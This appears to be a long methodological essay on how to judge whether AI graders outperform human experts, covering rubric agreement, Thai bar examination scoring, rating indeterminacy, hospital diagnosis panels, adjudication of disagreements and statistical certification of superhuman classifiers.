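An expert who compares two GDPval deliverables has to weigh accuracy, completeness, layout and style against each other. Two experts can agree about every fact in both documents and still prefer different ones, because one cares more about a wrong figure and the other about a confusing layout. MKA's criteria avoid this problem because each one states a value or feature that the deliverable should contain, so the experts mostly have to check whether it is there. The expert who wrote the task has already chosen the criteria and weighted each one from 1 to 5. Other experts might have chosen differently, but the agreement score does not measure those differences, because everyone marks from the same list.

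The smaller unit of judgment also makes the percentages look higher. If disagreements were independent, two experts who agree on 99.8% of criteria would give identical marks on all 71 criteria in about 87% of tasks, compared with about 6% for an expert and the grader.

The choice of criteria may also have raised agreement. Singh and colleagues tested agreement only on criteria with weights of 3 to 5, which make up about half of the total, and they removed some redundant passes. They warn that the result may not hold for minor formatting checks.

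Narrow criteria do not guarantee agreement. For PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues also asked for objective criteria that each covered one point, and an independent expert accepted 93.9% of them as valid. Yet their experts' kappa was about 0.6, compared with 0.996 for MKA. One likely reason is that PRBench also has criteria on things like practical usefulness and the handling of uncertainty, which are harder to check than a number. The physicians who marked HealthBench had similar trouble with criteria that called for a value judgment.

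A list of criteria can also miss things that matter. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, acknowledge that their grading checks only the listed points and does not look for false or unsupported statements elsewhere in an answer. MKA's grader does not receive the task's input files, so it cannot check such statements against them. The experts had the files, but they also judged only the listed criteria.

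Visual quality may be another gap. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to, among other things, turn its documents into images and check their layout. Experts then preferred its work five percentage points more often. Singh and colleagues marked Gemini 4 Carbon's GDPval work against written criteria, and it scored 88% with or without a tool for viewing images. They conclude that the important information in GDPval's input files is available as text. This is plausible, but the score may also have stayed the same because the criteria give little credit for the visual polish that experts notice when they compare two documents.

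One remedy is to add a check on the whole deliverable. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes a legal benchmark in which work that passes every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, meaning a significant claim that the source documents do not support. This catches errors that the criteria miss, but experts may disagree about which unsupported claims are significant.

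## Thai bar examination essays: disagreement about what the rules require

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) found that the detailed marking rules for the Thai bar examination leave an important point open. In the first phase, 42 people preparing for the bar and eight AI models each wrote three essays on partnership and company law. Three examiners with Bar Council training marked one question each, without knowing that some of the 150 essays came from AI. In the second phase, all three examiners and 26 automated judges graded the same 15 essays, five on each question. Each had the question, the official marking rules, a model answer and the essay.

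Under the rules, each essay gets a score from 0 to 10 based on whether its conclusion matches the model answer and how good its reasoning is. An essay with the correct conclusion gets 0–1 if its reasoning is "unusable", 2–5 if "somewhat acceptable", 5–6 if "acceptable", 7–8 if "good" and 9–10 if "very good".

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among the three automated judges that the researchers studied most closely. These estimates are rough because they are based on only 15 essays. The 95% intervals are −0.09 to 0.71 for the examiners and 0.54 to 0.91 for the judges.

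### Three essays that split the examiners

Most of the gap came from three essays on one question. A company had replaced its directors and registered the change, but the official gazette had not yet published it. Two of the former directors then bought refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. The company must pay because the seller acted in good faith, and the model answer bases this on Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code. According to Akarajaradwong and colleagues, three candidates reached the right conclusion without naming that section, and the rules do not specify how many marks to deduct for the omission.

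| Essay | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.4 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

Without these essays, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the three main judges. The examiners' overall alpha was 0.36, above the minimum of 0.2 that Omar and colleagues recommend for their test, even though their alpha on the company question alone was −0.34, which is worse than chance.

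None of the 26 automated judges reproduced A's reading on all three essays. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest, giving two of them very low scores, but across all 15 essays its scores correlated only 0.22 with A's. Three judges averaged between 4.5 and 5 on the disputed essays, and the other 22 averaged more than 5. Models that did well on the exam themselves were no more likely to grade as A did.

The 22 judges converged on the majority's reading a little less than Akarajaradwong and colleagues suggest. On essay 1, examiners B and C rated the reasoning "good", while the three main judges rated it "acceptable", a compromise that no examiner had chosen. The 22 judges also agreed with each other less (alpha of 0.56) than the main three did.

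A's reading may not be rare among Thai examiners either. If 60% of them shared it, a random panel of three would still have only one member who did 29% of the time.

### What happens when one examiner is left out

The published scores allow a leave-one-expert-out comparison. The next table shows the average distance between each removed examiner's scores and those of the remaining two, and between Claude 4.6 Opus's scores and those of the same two. The last column shows this distance for a hypothetical judge that gives examiner A's scores on the three disputed essays and Claude's on the other 12.

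| Examiner removed | Removed examiner | Claude 4.6 Opus | Claude with A's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.05 points | 0.88 points | 1.82 points |
| B | 1.35 points | 1.45 points | 1.45 points |
| C | 1.47 points | 1.37 points | 1.37 points |
| Average | 1.62 points | 1.23 points | 1.54 points |

Claude seems to be better than an examiner by 0.39 points, but only because it is much closer to B and C than A is. It is about level with B and C. If Claude had adopted A's reading, its lead would have shrunk to 0.08 points. These figures would be the same whether A was too strict or B and C were too lenient.

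Dropping A from the panel raises alpha from 0.36 to 0.76. B and C differ by 0.77 points on average, and Claude differs from them by 0.88, so it now looks slightly worse than an examiner. A judge that sides with the majority therefore benefits when the panel includes a dissenter, and loses that benefit if researchers remove the dissenter as an outlier.

A developer who selects the judge closest to this panel will probably get B and C's reading or a compromise, since the best-scoring judge follows the majority or, for numerical ratings, the mean. Scoring judges against a majority vote would remove A's reading from the reference. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), replacing individual annotators with their majority vote raised the alpha between AI and human labels by 0.08 on average. According to the paper, this does not make the labels more accurate, because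 the vote may override defensible minority interpretations.

### When more than one rating is acceptable

The examiners had to give each essay a single score, so an examiner who thought the rules allowed either "unusable" or "good" could not record this. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study this problem for automated judges in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They call an item indeterminate if a rater could reasonably accept more than one rating for it. A forced-choice question makes the rater pick one, so they propose asking instead for a "response set" of every rating the rater considers acceptable.

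Forced choices can misrank judges because people and AI models may settle the same doubt differently. The next table adds labels to a numerical example from Guerdan and colleagues. Some people think a comment could count as either toxic or not toxic and pick "not toxic" when forced to choose, whereas both judges pick "toxic" when they have the same doubt. Each judge's percentages come from asking it many times.

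| | Accepts only "toxic" | Accepts only "not toxic" | Accepts both | Picks "toxic" when forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Judge X | 0% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Judge Y | 40% | 50% | 10% | 50% |

Judge X matches people's forced choices perfectly, but it accepts "not toxic" every time, while people accept it 60% of the time. Judge Y agrees exactly with people about which answers are acceptable, even though its forced choices don't match theirs perfectly. Forced choices alone cannot reveal this, because infinitely many combinations of response sets lead to the same 40%.

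Guerdan and colleagues instead compare how often people and the judge accept each option, average the squared differences, and rank the judge with the smallest average as best. They argue that whoever uses the judge should decide how to handle doubtful cases. A cautious forum, for example, could hide every comment that a good share of raters would accept as toxic, even if most raters would pick "not toxic" when forced to choose one.

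The tests covered 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual accuracy and summary quality, and used eight models that much stronger ones have since replaced. On the toxicity task, the forced-choice comparison ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh. The response-set comparison ranked Mistral Small first, and Claude's decisions about which comments to hide were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were. For summary fluency, one forced-choice measure selected GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose estimate of the share of fluent summaries was off by 28 percentage points more than the best judge's.

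These are among the worst cases, and on one task about logical inference the same judge was best either way. The toxicity task also used comments that raters were known to disagree about. A more important limitation is that Guerdan and colleagues constructed the response sets instead of collecting them from people. They assumed a probability that a rater who chose the negative label, such as "not toxic", would have accepted the positive one too, and varied it over the range measured in the AI judges. The best forced-choice measure, which compares the full spread of people's choices with the judge's, did nearly as well as response sets until this probability reached about 0.2 to 0.3. The experiments show that the effect can be large, but they don't establish how large it is with real raters.

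The simplest remedy Guerdan and colleagues recommend is to add an option such as "maybe" or "tie" and define exactly when to use it. Some evidence suggests that AI judges would use such an option sensibly. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), people and models classified the reasoning in court opinions, and the models were less certain on questions where the three human annotators disagreed. If researchers cannot define such an option, Guerdan and colleagues advise collecting response sets, at least for a small sample.

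Response sets would be harder to use for the bar essays, because eight categories allow 255 sets, and three examiners are far too few to estimate how common each set is. But asking A whether "good" was also defensible would have been informative. If A had said yes, the dispute would have been mostly about how to settle a doubt that all the examiners shared. If A had said no, the examiners would have had a real disagreement, which recording every acceptable option cannot resolve.

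### Disagreement as error or as legitimate variety

One view is that every item has a right rating and experts sometimes miss it. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, express this as a sum:

observed rating = true rating + effect of the item's difficulty + rater's stable tendency + momentary slip.

If this is correct, a judge can be better than the experts by handling difficult items well, not being habitually lenient or strict, and making fewer slips. Slips are independent errors, while difficult items can also cause shared errors.

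The opposing view is that qualified people can rate the same item differently without any of them being wrong. A second version of Chew and colleagues' model allows for this by giving each rater their own true rating. On this view, even perfectly careful examiners would disagree, and a judge that always gave B and C's score would misrepresent the profession. A judge that gave essay 1 the panel's average of 5.3 would also misrepresent it, because none of the examiners would accept that score. A judge should reproduce the range of views, for instance by estimating that a third of examiners would give the essay a 1 and the rest a 7 or an 8. Omar and colleagues recommend variants of their test for judges that must represent several perspectives.

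When examiners disagree about what the rules require, "better than the experts" could mean that an AI judge more accurately predicts how examiners will split than any one of them could, or that it applies a chosen reading of the rules more consistently. It cannot mean that the judge is closer to the right answer. A judge that was better in either of the first two senses might not score well in a leave-one-expert-out comparison.

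Both views have practical problems. Treating disagreement as error gives the majority an authority it may not deserve, especially in a panel of three. Treating it as variety can excuse plain mistakes and leaves an exam board without a decision, since a candidate can't receive both a 1 and a 7.

### Telling error from variety

Most tasks probably involve some of each. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) found both when they tried to separate them in *VariErr NLI*. Four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They could give more than one label and wrote a reason for each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's reasons without names and judged whether each one made sense. A label counted as an error if the annotators who gave it rejected all their own reasons for it.

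By this standard, 37.6% of the 500 items contained at least one error. Removing the reasons that their own writers had rejected raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, so a good deal of the disagreement had been error. But the items still had 1.5 different labels on average, down from 1.76. (Weber-Genzel and colleagues used items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so both figures are higher than they would be for typical items.)

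Alpha rose further, to 0.69, when at least two of the three other annotators instead had to find a reason convincing. That increase is weaker evidence of error, because the rule removes minority views whether or not they are mistaken. On the bar essays, the rule would probably remove A's reading, whereas A might keep it on a second look.

Having examiners grade the same essays again without seeing their first grades would help reveal slips, as it would for the HealthBench physicians, who disagreed more when context was missing. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), people who reviewed their own error reports on translations found errors they had missed, even though the review wasn't blind. However, a verdict that an examiner repeats may still be wrong, since an examiner who has misunderstood a rule will misapply it every time.

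Showing experts a conflicting answer is less conclusive. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), annotators saw a model's conflicting label for difficult images. In about half the cases, they either admitted a mistake or added the model's label to their own. The published figure combines these two responses, although adding a label may mean that both labels were acceptable.

Experts may disagree about the facts or about how much those facts matter. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people compared 23 pairs of AI responses. Agreement on which response was better overall fell as low as 40% on some pairs, while agreement on specific attributes never fell below 58%. They may have weighed the same attributes differently, but this is weak evidence because the researchers chose nearly all the pairs from cases where AI judges had disagreed.

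Akarajaradwong and colleagues argue that the examiners likewise saw the same facts and disagreed only about how to classify them. The published comments only partly support this. A objected that essay 2 ignored the distinction between registering and publishing the change of directors, while GPT-5.4 Pro credited the essay with citing it. Claude seemed to credit the essay with using Section 1023/1, which Gemini found missing. Anyone with the essay could check these points, so some of the graders may simply have misread it.

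The marking rules also provide some evidence against A's score on essay 1. Examiners must mark each issue separately, and the model answer gives five points to each of the question's two parts. Section 1023/1 matters only for the part about the former directors. The essay also reached the right conclusion on the other part, about a purchase by the new directors. An examiner who gave almost nothing for the part about the former directors but considered the reasoning on the new directors "good" would give about 4 in total, not 1. A may have had other objections to the part about the new directors, but the published comment mentions only the missing section.

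This argument does not determine how many of the first part's marks an answer should lose for the omission. The Bar Council could settle this by adding a rule, and a judge that followed the rule could then be more accurate than examiners who did not. Until then, the most helpful judge might point out the gap and give a score under each reading, but a comparison based on single scores would not reward this.

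## South African hospital diagnoses: looking again at the disagreements

An agreement score counts every difference between a judge and a panel against the judge. Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, compared an automated judge's scores for hospital diagnoses with physicians' scores. They then re-examined some of the largest differences and found that some were not due to errors by the judge.

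The 300 cases came from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. For each case, two specialists studied the full record separately and then met to agree on a diagnosis. These first panels also scored 330 other diagnoses of the same patients, 300 from AI models and 30 from the hospital's doctors, against their own. The scores ran from 1 to 5 and covered the diagnosis itself, the list of possible diagnoses at admission, the clinical reasoning, and how safe the patient would be if doctors acted on the diagnosis.

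Second panels re-scored 30 of the AI diagnoses. The automated judge was a "jury" of three models (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3), whose scores Rouillard and colleagues averaged. Both the second panels and the jury saw only the diagnosis under review and the first panel's own diagnosis and reasoning, not the patient records.

| Agreement with the first panels | Jury, rank correlation | Second panels, rank correlation | Jury, weighted kappa | Second panels, weighted kappa |
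|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Possible diagnoses at admission | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Safety | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The jury is ahead of the second panels on every measure, but the panels' figures are very uncertain because they scored only 30 diagnoses. Their correlation of 0.40, for example, has a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.67. On the same 30 diagnoses, the jury's rank correlations were still higher by 0.12 to 0.40. The kappas were closer, and the second panels were slightly ahead on the diagnosis score.

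The jury did better on correlation than on kappa because it was strict. Its scores were on average 0.9 to 1.3 points below the first panels', which lowers kappa but doesn't affect rank correlation. The second panels were also stricter than the first, but only by 0.1 to 0.7 points.

Rouillard and colleagues corrected for the jury's strictness by fitting a curve that converts each model's scores into the scores the first panels would typically have given. This removed the average gap and raised the jury's kappa on the diagnosis score from 0.44 to 0.54. On the 30 shared diagnoses, the calibrated jury matched or beat the second panels on every measure. But nobody calibrated the second panels, so that comparison favours the jury. Calibration also assumes that the first panels were right to be more generous. If the jury was right to be strict, calibration made its scores less accurate while bringing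 them closer to the first panels' scores.

### Severe misses and disputed cases

Rouillard and colleagues also counted severe misses, which are diagnoses that the first panel considered dangerous (a safety score of 1 or 2) and another judge scored at least three points higher. The rate was 4.2% for the jury and 16.7% for the second panels, apparently 4 of 95 diagnoses and 2 of 12. With only 12 diagnoses, the second panels' true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 48%. The paper's list of disputed cases implies that the jury had at most one severe miss among those 12, so the jury and the second panels differ by only one or two cases on the 12 diagnoses they both scored.

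All these comparisons use the first panel's diagnosis as the standard. The jury's instructions presented that diagnosis as the truth, and the jury had no patient record to check it against. If a panel had mistaken pneumonia for tuberculosis, a jury that followed its instructions would give a low score to a correct diagnosis of pneumonia, and the study would count that as good judging. The results can show that the jury applied the first panels' standard more faithfully than other physicians did, but not that it judged the cases more accurately than the first panels.

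The disputed cases show that the first panels made mistakes. In one, the panel gave a diagnosis a low safety score for leaving out tuberculosis, which it had included. In another, the panel considered a diagnosis of stroke dangerous because doctors manage strokes differently in younger patients. The panel knew the patient's age, which was not available to the AI models. In a third, the models focused on the correct final diagnosis and overlooked the risk from a wrong one at admission, although their instructions had not explained how to weigh the two.

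The panel was wrong in the first case, the models were given incomplete information in the second, and the models were at least partly at fault in the third. An agreement score counts all three as errors by the judge, and telling them apart requires going back to the evidence.

### Estimating accuracy from who wins

Adjudication can turn this kind of checking into a measurement. A good design would have four steps:

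1. Have the judge and an expert give verdicts on the same items, and draw a random sample of the items on which they differ.
2. Remove anything that reveals which verdict came from which, and shuffle the order.
3. Give both verdicts, the reasons for them and the original evidence to experts who took no part in the first round. Let them answer "neither" or "both are defensible" as well as picking a winner.
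4. Count how often each side wins.

If d is the share of all items on which the two differ, w the share of those that the judge wins and l the share that the expert wins, then

judge's accuracy − expert's accuracy = d × (w − l).

For yes-or-no verdicts, the items on which the two agree don't affect the difference in their accuracy, because they are either both right or both wrong on each one.

Suppose a judge and a physician each decide whether 1,000 diagnoses are safe, and they differ on 200. New experts examine 100 of the 200 and side with the judge on 65 and the physician on 35. The judge's estimated lead is 0.2 × (0.65 − 0.35), or 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 10 points. If those counts were reversed, the judge would be 6 points behind, but the two would still agree on 80% of diagnoses. We therefore cannot tell from their agreement rate which is better.

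The fresh experts do not have to be perfect. If they pick the wrong side 10% of the time, regardless of which side is right, the estimated lead will be too small but will still favour the same side. A measured lead of 6 points would then mean a true lead of 7.5.

### SAFE and two studies of research quality

A well-known use of this method is in Google DeepMind's 2024 paper *Long-form factuality in large language models*, which introduced SAFE, an automated fact-checker that splits a long answer into separate facts and checks each one with Google searches. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE matched human raters on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76. Maginative's *Google DeepMind's New Research Shows LLMs Can Outperform Humans in Fact-Checking*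 reports that the 100 were a random sample, so the result should hold for the rest. Even if the raters were right in all the other 24, SAFE was about 15 percentage points more accurate than they were (0.28 × (0.76 − 0.24)).

The paper called this performance "superhuman". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic, objected that this might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker", since the raters were crowd workers, not professional fact-checkers. The objection is fair, because adjudication compares a judge only with whoever gave the other verdicts. SAFE's lead also depends on the kind of fact. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE with a newer model on claims from AI-written research reports, where the evidence is often spread across whole papers. SAFE got only 55.9% of the claims right.

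Automated judges have done worse than human raters when the human ratings were stronger. In *Analysis of Item-Level Disagreement Between Researchers and ChatGPT on the PEDro Scale*, Valera-Calero, Monclús-Díez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 answer yes-or-no questions about the quality of 227 physiotherapy trials. They compared its answers with ratings from published reviews, in which at least two people had rated each trial and settled their differences. On the ten questions that count towards a trial's score, the researchers sided with GPT-5 in 92 of 230 disagreements and with the published ratings in the other 138.

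*Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* describes a similar test of GPT-5-mini. An expert re-judged 85 disputed ratings and sided with the human reviewers on 40 and the model on 26. The expert chose something in between on the other 19, so adjudicators need more than two options.

| Automated judge | Compared with | Agreement | Disagreements won | Disagreements lost | Implied lead in accuracy |
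|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Crowd workers | 72% | 76 of 100 | at most 24 | at least 15 points |
| GPT-5 | Published reviews | 90% | 92 of 230 | 138 | −2 points |
| GPT-5-mini | Human reviewers | 92% | 26 of 85 | 40 | −1 point |

Of the three systems, SAFE had the lowest agreement with its human counterparts and was the only one to outperform them, but the tasks and the people differ too much to rank the systems.

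### Grading eye scans twice

Adjudication can also improve the reference itself, as in the Japanese adaptation of HealthBench. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) gives an earlier and more detailed example. Three retina specialists graded photographs of the back of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. Each worked alone at first, then all three discussed every photograph they had graded differently until they agreed.

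In their final consensus, the specialists found moderate or worse disease in 210 of the 1,813 gradable photographs. Their majority vote before the discussion had missed 25 of these, or 11.9%. Each specialist alone had missed between 18% and 26%. At least one of them had usually seen something the others overlooked, and a vote gave that person no chance to point it out.

Krause and colleagues also compared the consensus with the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists, and a specialist recorded a likely reason for each of the 193 differences. Missed microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) accounted for 69. Another 39 were about whether a mark was disease or an artefact such as dust on the lens. These are mostly questions of fact that a closer look can settle. Other differences arose because the official definitions were unclear about the boundaries between grades. The specialists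 resolved those by agreeing on more precise definitions, so during adjudication they partly set the standard they then applied.

The better reference also made improvements easier to see. Krause and colleagues trained a program to grade the same photographs and gave it images of increasing resolution. They measured how well it separated eyes with at least mild disease from healthy ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. As resolution increased, the program's score rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated consensus but barely rose against the specialists' majority vote. The vote had missed many mild cases, so the program's score did not rise when it found them.

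As in the Japanese study, the specialists discussed only the photographs on which they had differed, so the errors they shared stayed in the reference. Adding the automated judge's verdict to the comparison would help, because the specialists could then re-examine photographs on which they had all agreed but the automated judge had differed.

### The 20 most disputed hospital cases

In a companion paper, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026), the South African researchers had the two most senior panels re-diagnose the 20 cases on which the first panels and the AI models had differed most. Judged against the senior panels' diagnoses, nine of ten AI models scored higher than the first panels. The models averaged 2.93 out of 5 and the first panels 2.57, although only two models had a clear statistical lead.

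This concerns AI models as diagnosticians, not as judges, but the same method applies. The result is good evidence that some of the models' apparent failures were really the panels' errors. It is weaker evidence that the models are better diagnosticians in general, for three reasons:

- The researchers chose the most extreme disagreements instead of a random sample. When nearly all the models contradict a panel, the panel is more likely than usual to be wrong. The first panels may have won most of the milder disagreements.
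- The senior panels saw both sides' diagnoses and apparently knew which came from AI.
- The AI jury did the scoring. Rouillard and colleagues found that its members did not favour diagnoses from their own companies' models, but that check would not reveal a preference for AI-written diagnoses over human ones.

Choosing the most suspicious cases is a sensible way to find errors. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that when language models contradicted a human label with more than 95% confidence, over two-thirds of those labels were wrong. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an AI checker examined 998 cybersecurity exam answers that most models had disputed and judged 23.8% of them to be mislabelled. Two people then reviewed 50 of the checker's decisions and confirmed 46. According to the paper, 23.8% is not the error rate of the whole benchmark, because the disputed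 answers were the most likely to be wrong. For the same reason, a count of wins on hand-picked disagreements cannot go into the formula for the accuracy difference.

### When the wrong side is more persuasive

Language models write fluent arguments for wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose the judge and the physician in the earlier example are equally accurate, each right on 100 of the 200 disputed diagnoses. If the fresh experts always side with the judge when it is right, and are persuaded by its argument 30% of the time when it is wrong, they will side with it on 130 of the 200 diagnoses, or 65%, the same result that seemed to show a 6-point lead.

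Hiding the source does not prevent this, because the argument itself is misleading. People also tend to accept what they are shown. Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2021), in *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, asked crowd workers to check links between names in a text and Wikipedia pages. In most cases, the workers approved links from two programs at least as often as links from the original human annotators, but they approved nearly everything. Adjudicators who are shown two conflicting verdicts must at least reject one.

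Researchers can include items with known answers to measure how often adjudicators are misled. Huang and colleagues did this with specialists who had to decide whether claims in AI-written research reports were supported by the evidence. About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests, most containing errors the researchers had planted. Working alone, the specialists were right on 60.8% of the tests. They then reviewed an AI system's verdicts and evidence and could change their own answers. After three rounds with successively stronger systems, the AI-assisted specialists were right on 90.9%.

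The paper breaks down what appears to be the first of these rounds:

| Before the review | Share of test claims | Specialists right after the review |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 44.8% | all |
| Specialist wrong, AI right | 28.0% | 80% |
| Specialist right, AI wrong | 16.1% | 83% |
| Both wrong | 11.2% | none |

The specialists gave up a correct answer in 17% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and kept a wrong one in 20% of the cases where it was right. The AI was 11.9 points more accurate than the specialists had been at first (28.0 − 16.1). Using their final answers as the adjudication would still have put the AI ahead, but by only 6.3 points, just over half the actual difference. These specialists were reviewing their own verdicts, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds. Fresh adjudicators would not have that problem, but they might be easier to mislead.

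### Errors that never become disagreements

The review never corrected the cases in which the specialist and the AI were both wrong (the last row of the table). Stronger AI systems must have exposed some of these shared errors later, because the specialists' final accuracy was 90.9%, and they could have reached only 88.8% without correcting any of them. A new judge with different weaknesses can turn a shared error into a disagreement, but any error it also makes will stay hidden.

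A related problem arises in medical statistics with "discrepancy analysis", in which researchers compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect older one and use a third test only where the two differ. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review, reports that experts typically advise against this method because its estimates are biased. Results can be recounted as correct when the third test supports the new one, but results on which both tests were wrong are never rechecked and still count as correct. Huang and colleagues' re-examination of SciFact, an older fact-checking benchmark, has the same weakness. They reviewed only the cases where their system had disagreed with the benchmark, and the system's estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7%.

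The estimated difference in accuracy between two judges is more reliable than the estimate for either one, because shared errors lower both accuracies equally. In the example of 1,000 diagnoses, assuming that all 800 shared verdicts were right gives an accuracy of 93% for the judge and 87% for the physician. If 5% of those verdicts were wrong, the true figures would be 89% and 83%, but the judge would still lead by 6 points. To estimate the accuracies themselves, the fresh experts would also have to examine a random sample of the agreements.

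That works only if the fresh experts can recognise the errors. Suppose the judge is right on 130 of the 200 disputed diagnoses, but 60 of those contradict a mistaken belief held by the whole profession. Fresh experts with the same training would side with the physician on those 60. The judge would then win only 70 of the 200 and appear 6 points worse than the physician when it is 6 points better. Hiding the source of each diagnosis would not help. The adjudicators would need evidence that does not depend on the profession's beliefs, such as a biopsy or what later happened to the patient.

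## Certifying a better-than-expert judge from agreement alone

Settling disputes by closer examination takes more expert time, and sometimes evidence that nobody has. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu looked for a way to show, from the original verdicts alone, that a model is more accurate than the average human annotator, without knowing the right answer to any item. Their method calculates an upper bound on the annotators' average accuracy and a lower bound on the model's accuracy. If the model's lower bound is above the annotators' upper bound, the model must be more accurate. They developed the method for automated classifiers, but the mathematics would also work for a person assisted by AI.

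### A ceiling for the experts and a floor for the judge

The ceiling comes from the fact that two experts always agree when both are right. Xu, Walder and Xu assume that an expert is at least as likely to be right when another expert is right as in general. This is plausible, since most experts get the easy items right. Two experts of accuracy p are then both right on at least p² of the items, so they agree on at least p² of them. Turned around, this gives

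experts' average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between two experts).

The floor is the judge's agreement with the experts' combined verdict, which is usually a majority vote:

judge's accuracy ≥ judge's agreement with the combined verdict.

This follows from splitting the items by whether the combined verdict is right. Where it is right, the judge matches it exactly when the judge is right, so these items add equally to agreement and accuracy. Where the combined verdict is wrong, every match is a mistake by the judge. The floor therefore holds if the judge gets at least as many of these items right as it gets wrong by repeating the panel's mistake. This is guaranteed if we assume that, on these items, the judge is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one. For yes-or-no verdicts, the judge has to be right on at least half of the items that the panel gets wrong.

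The 2023 version of *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* describes this assumption as mild, because even random guessing satisfies it.

### Three experts and a perfect judge

Suppose three experts are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors. Any two of them agree on 68% of items, so the ceiling is √0.68, or 82.5%. Their majority is right 89.6% of the time, and a perfect judge agrees with it at the same rate, which sets the floor. The floor is 7.1 points above the ceiling, so the judge passes.

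Real studies only estimate these figures from a sample. Xu, Walder and Xu allow for this with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. With N items, the chance that the experts' measured agreement is too low by t_u or more is at most exp(−2N·t_u²). The chance that the judge's measured agreement is too high by t_l or more is at most exp(−2N·t_l²). They choose t_u and t_l so that together they use up the whole gap:

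judge's agreement − t_l = √(experts' agreement + t_u).

The confidence that the judge is better is then at least

1 − exp(−2N·t_u²) − exp(−2N·t_l²).

In the example, t_u and t_l are each about 0.045, and 95% confidence requires just over 900 items. A simpler rule in the paper, which sets t_u to half the gap, requires about 1,200. Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative because it doesn't account for how much the verdicts vary. An ordinary significance test would have an 80% chance of detecting the same gap with about 120 items.

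The method also misses many good judges. A judge with independent errors must be right about 91% of the time for its agreement with the majority to reach 82.5%. A judge that is right 85% of the time is better than the experts but would not pass, no matter how many items were used.

If the reference is a single expert, even a perfect judge fails, because it scores 80% and the ceiling is 82.5%. A perfect judge agrees with an expert exactly as often as the expert is right, and the ceiling is never lower than that. Comparisons with one expert at a time, as in HealthBench and GDPval, therefore cannot certify a perfect judge.

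### The stricter ceiling

The square-root formula above is an approximation that can fail if the experts differ in accuracy. If one expert is always right and another flips a coin, they agree on 50% of yes-or-no items. The formula gives a ceiling of 70.7%, but their average accuracy is 75%.

Xu, Walder and Xu also give a stricter ceiling that avoids this problem. It is the square root of the average agreement over all pairs of experts, including each expert paired with themselves, where agreement is always 100%. For the three experts, the average is (3 × 1 + 6 × 0.68)/9, or 0.787, so the ceiling is 88.7%. The perfect judge's margin shrinks from 7.1 points to 0.9, and confirming it with 95% confidence would take about 55,000 items.

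Adding experts helps in two ways. The majority becomes more accurate, and the experts' agreement with themselves makes up less of the average.

| Experts, each right 80% of the time | Perfect judge's agreement with the majority | Approximate ceiling | Stricter ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.6% | 82.5% | 88.7% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 82.5% | 84.6% |

Few studies of expert work have this many experts and items. In *The Alien Space of Science*, the five experts' 58% agreement gives an approximate ceiling of 76%. The automated judge matched their majority on eight of ten pairs, or 80%, above the approximate ceiling but below the stricter one of 81.5%. If the same percentages held in a larger study, it would take about 3,400 pairs to show with 95% confidence that the judge exceeds even the approximate ceiling.

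### Coloured shapes, film reviews and sentence pairs

Xu, Walder and Xu first tried the method on two tasks with known answers. Ten crowd workers picked the most common colour in each of 100 images and the most common shape in each of another 100. Each image contained 20 to 40 objects. On average, the workers were right 83.6% of the time about colour and 54.2% about shape. An image-recognition model trained on 512 examples passed both ceilings once the panel had more than four workers for colour and more than six for shape. A weaker model, trained on 128 examples, did not clearly pass the colour ceiling.

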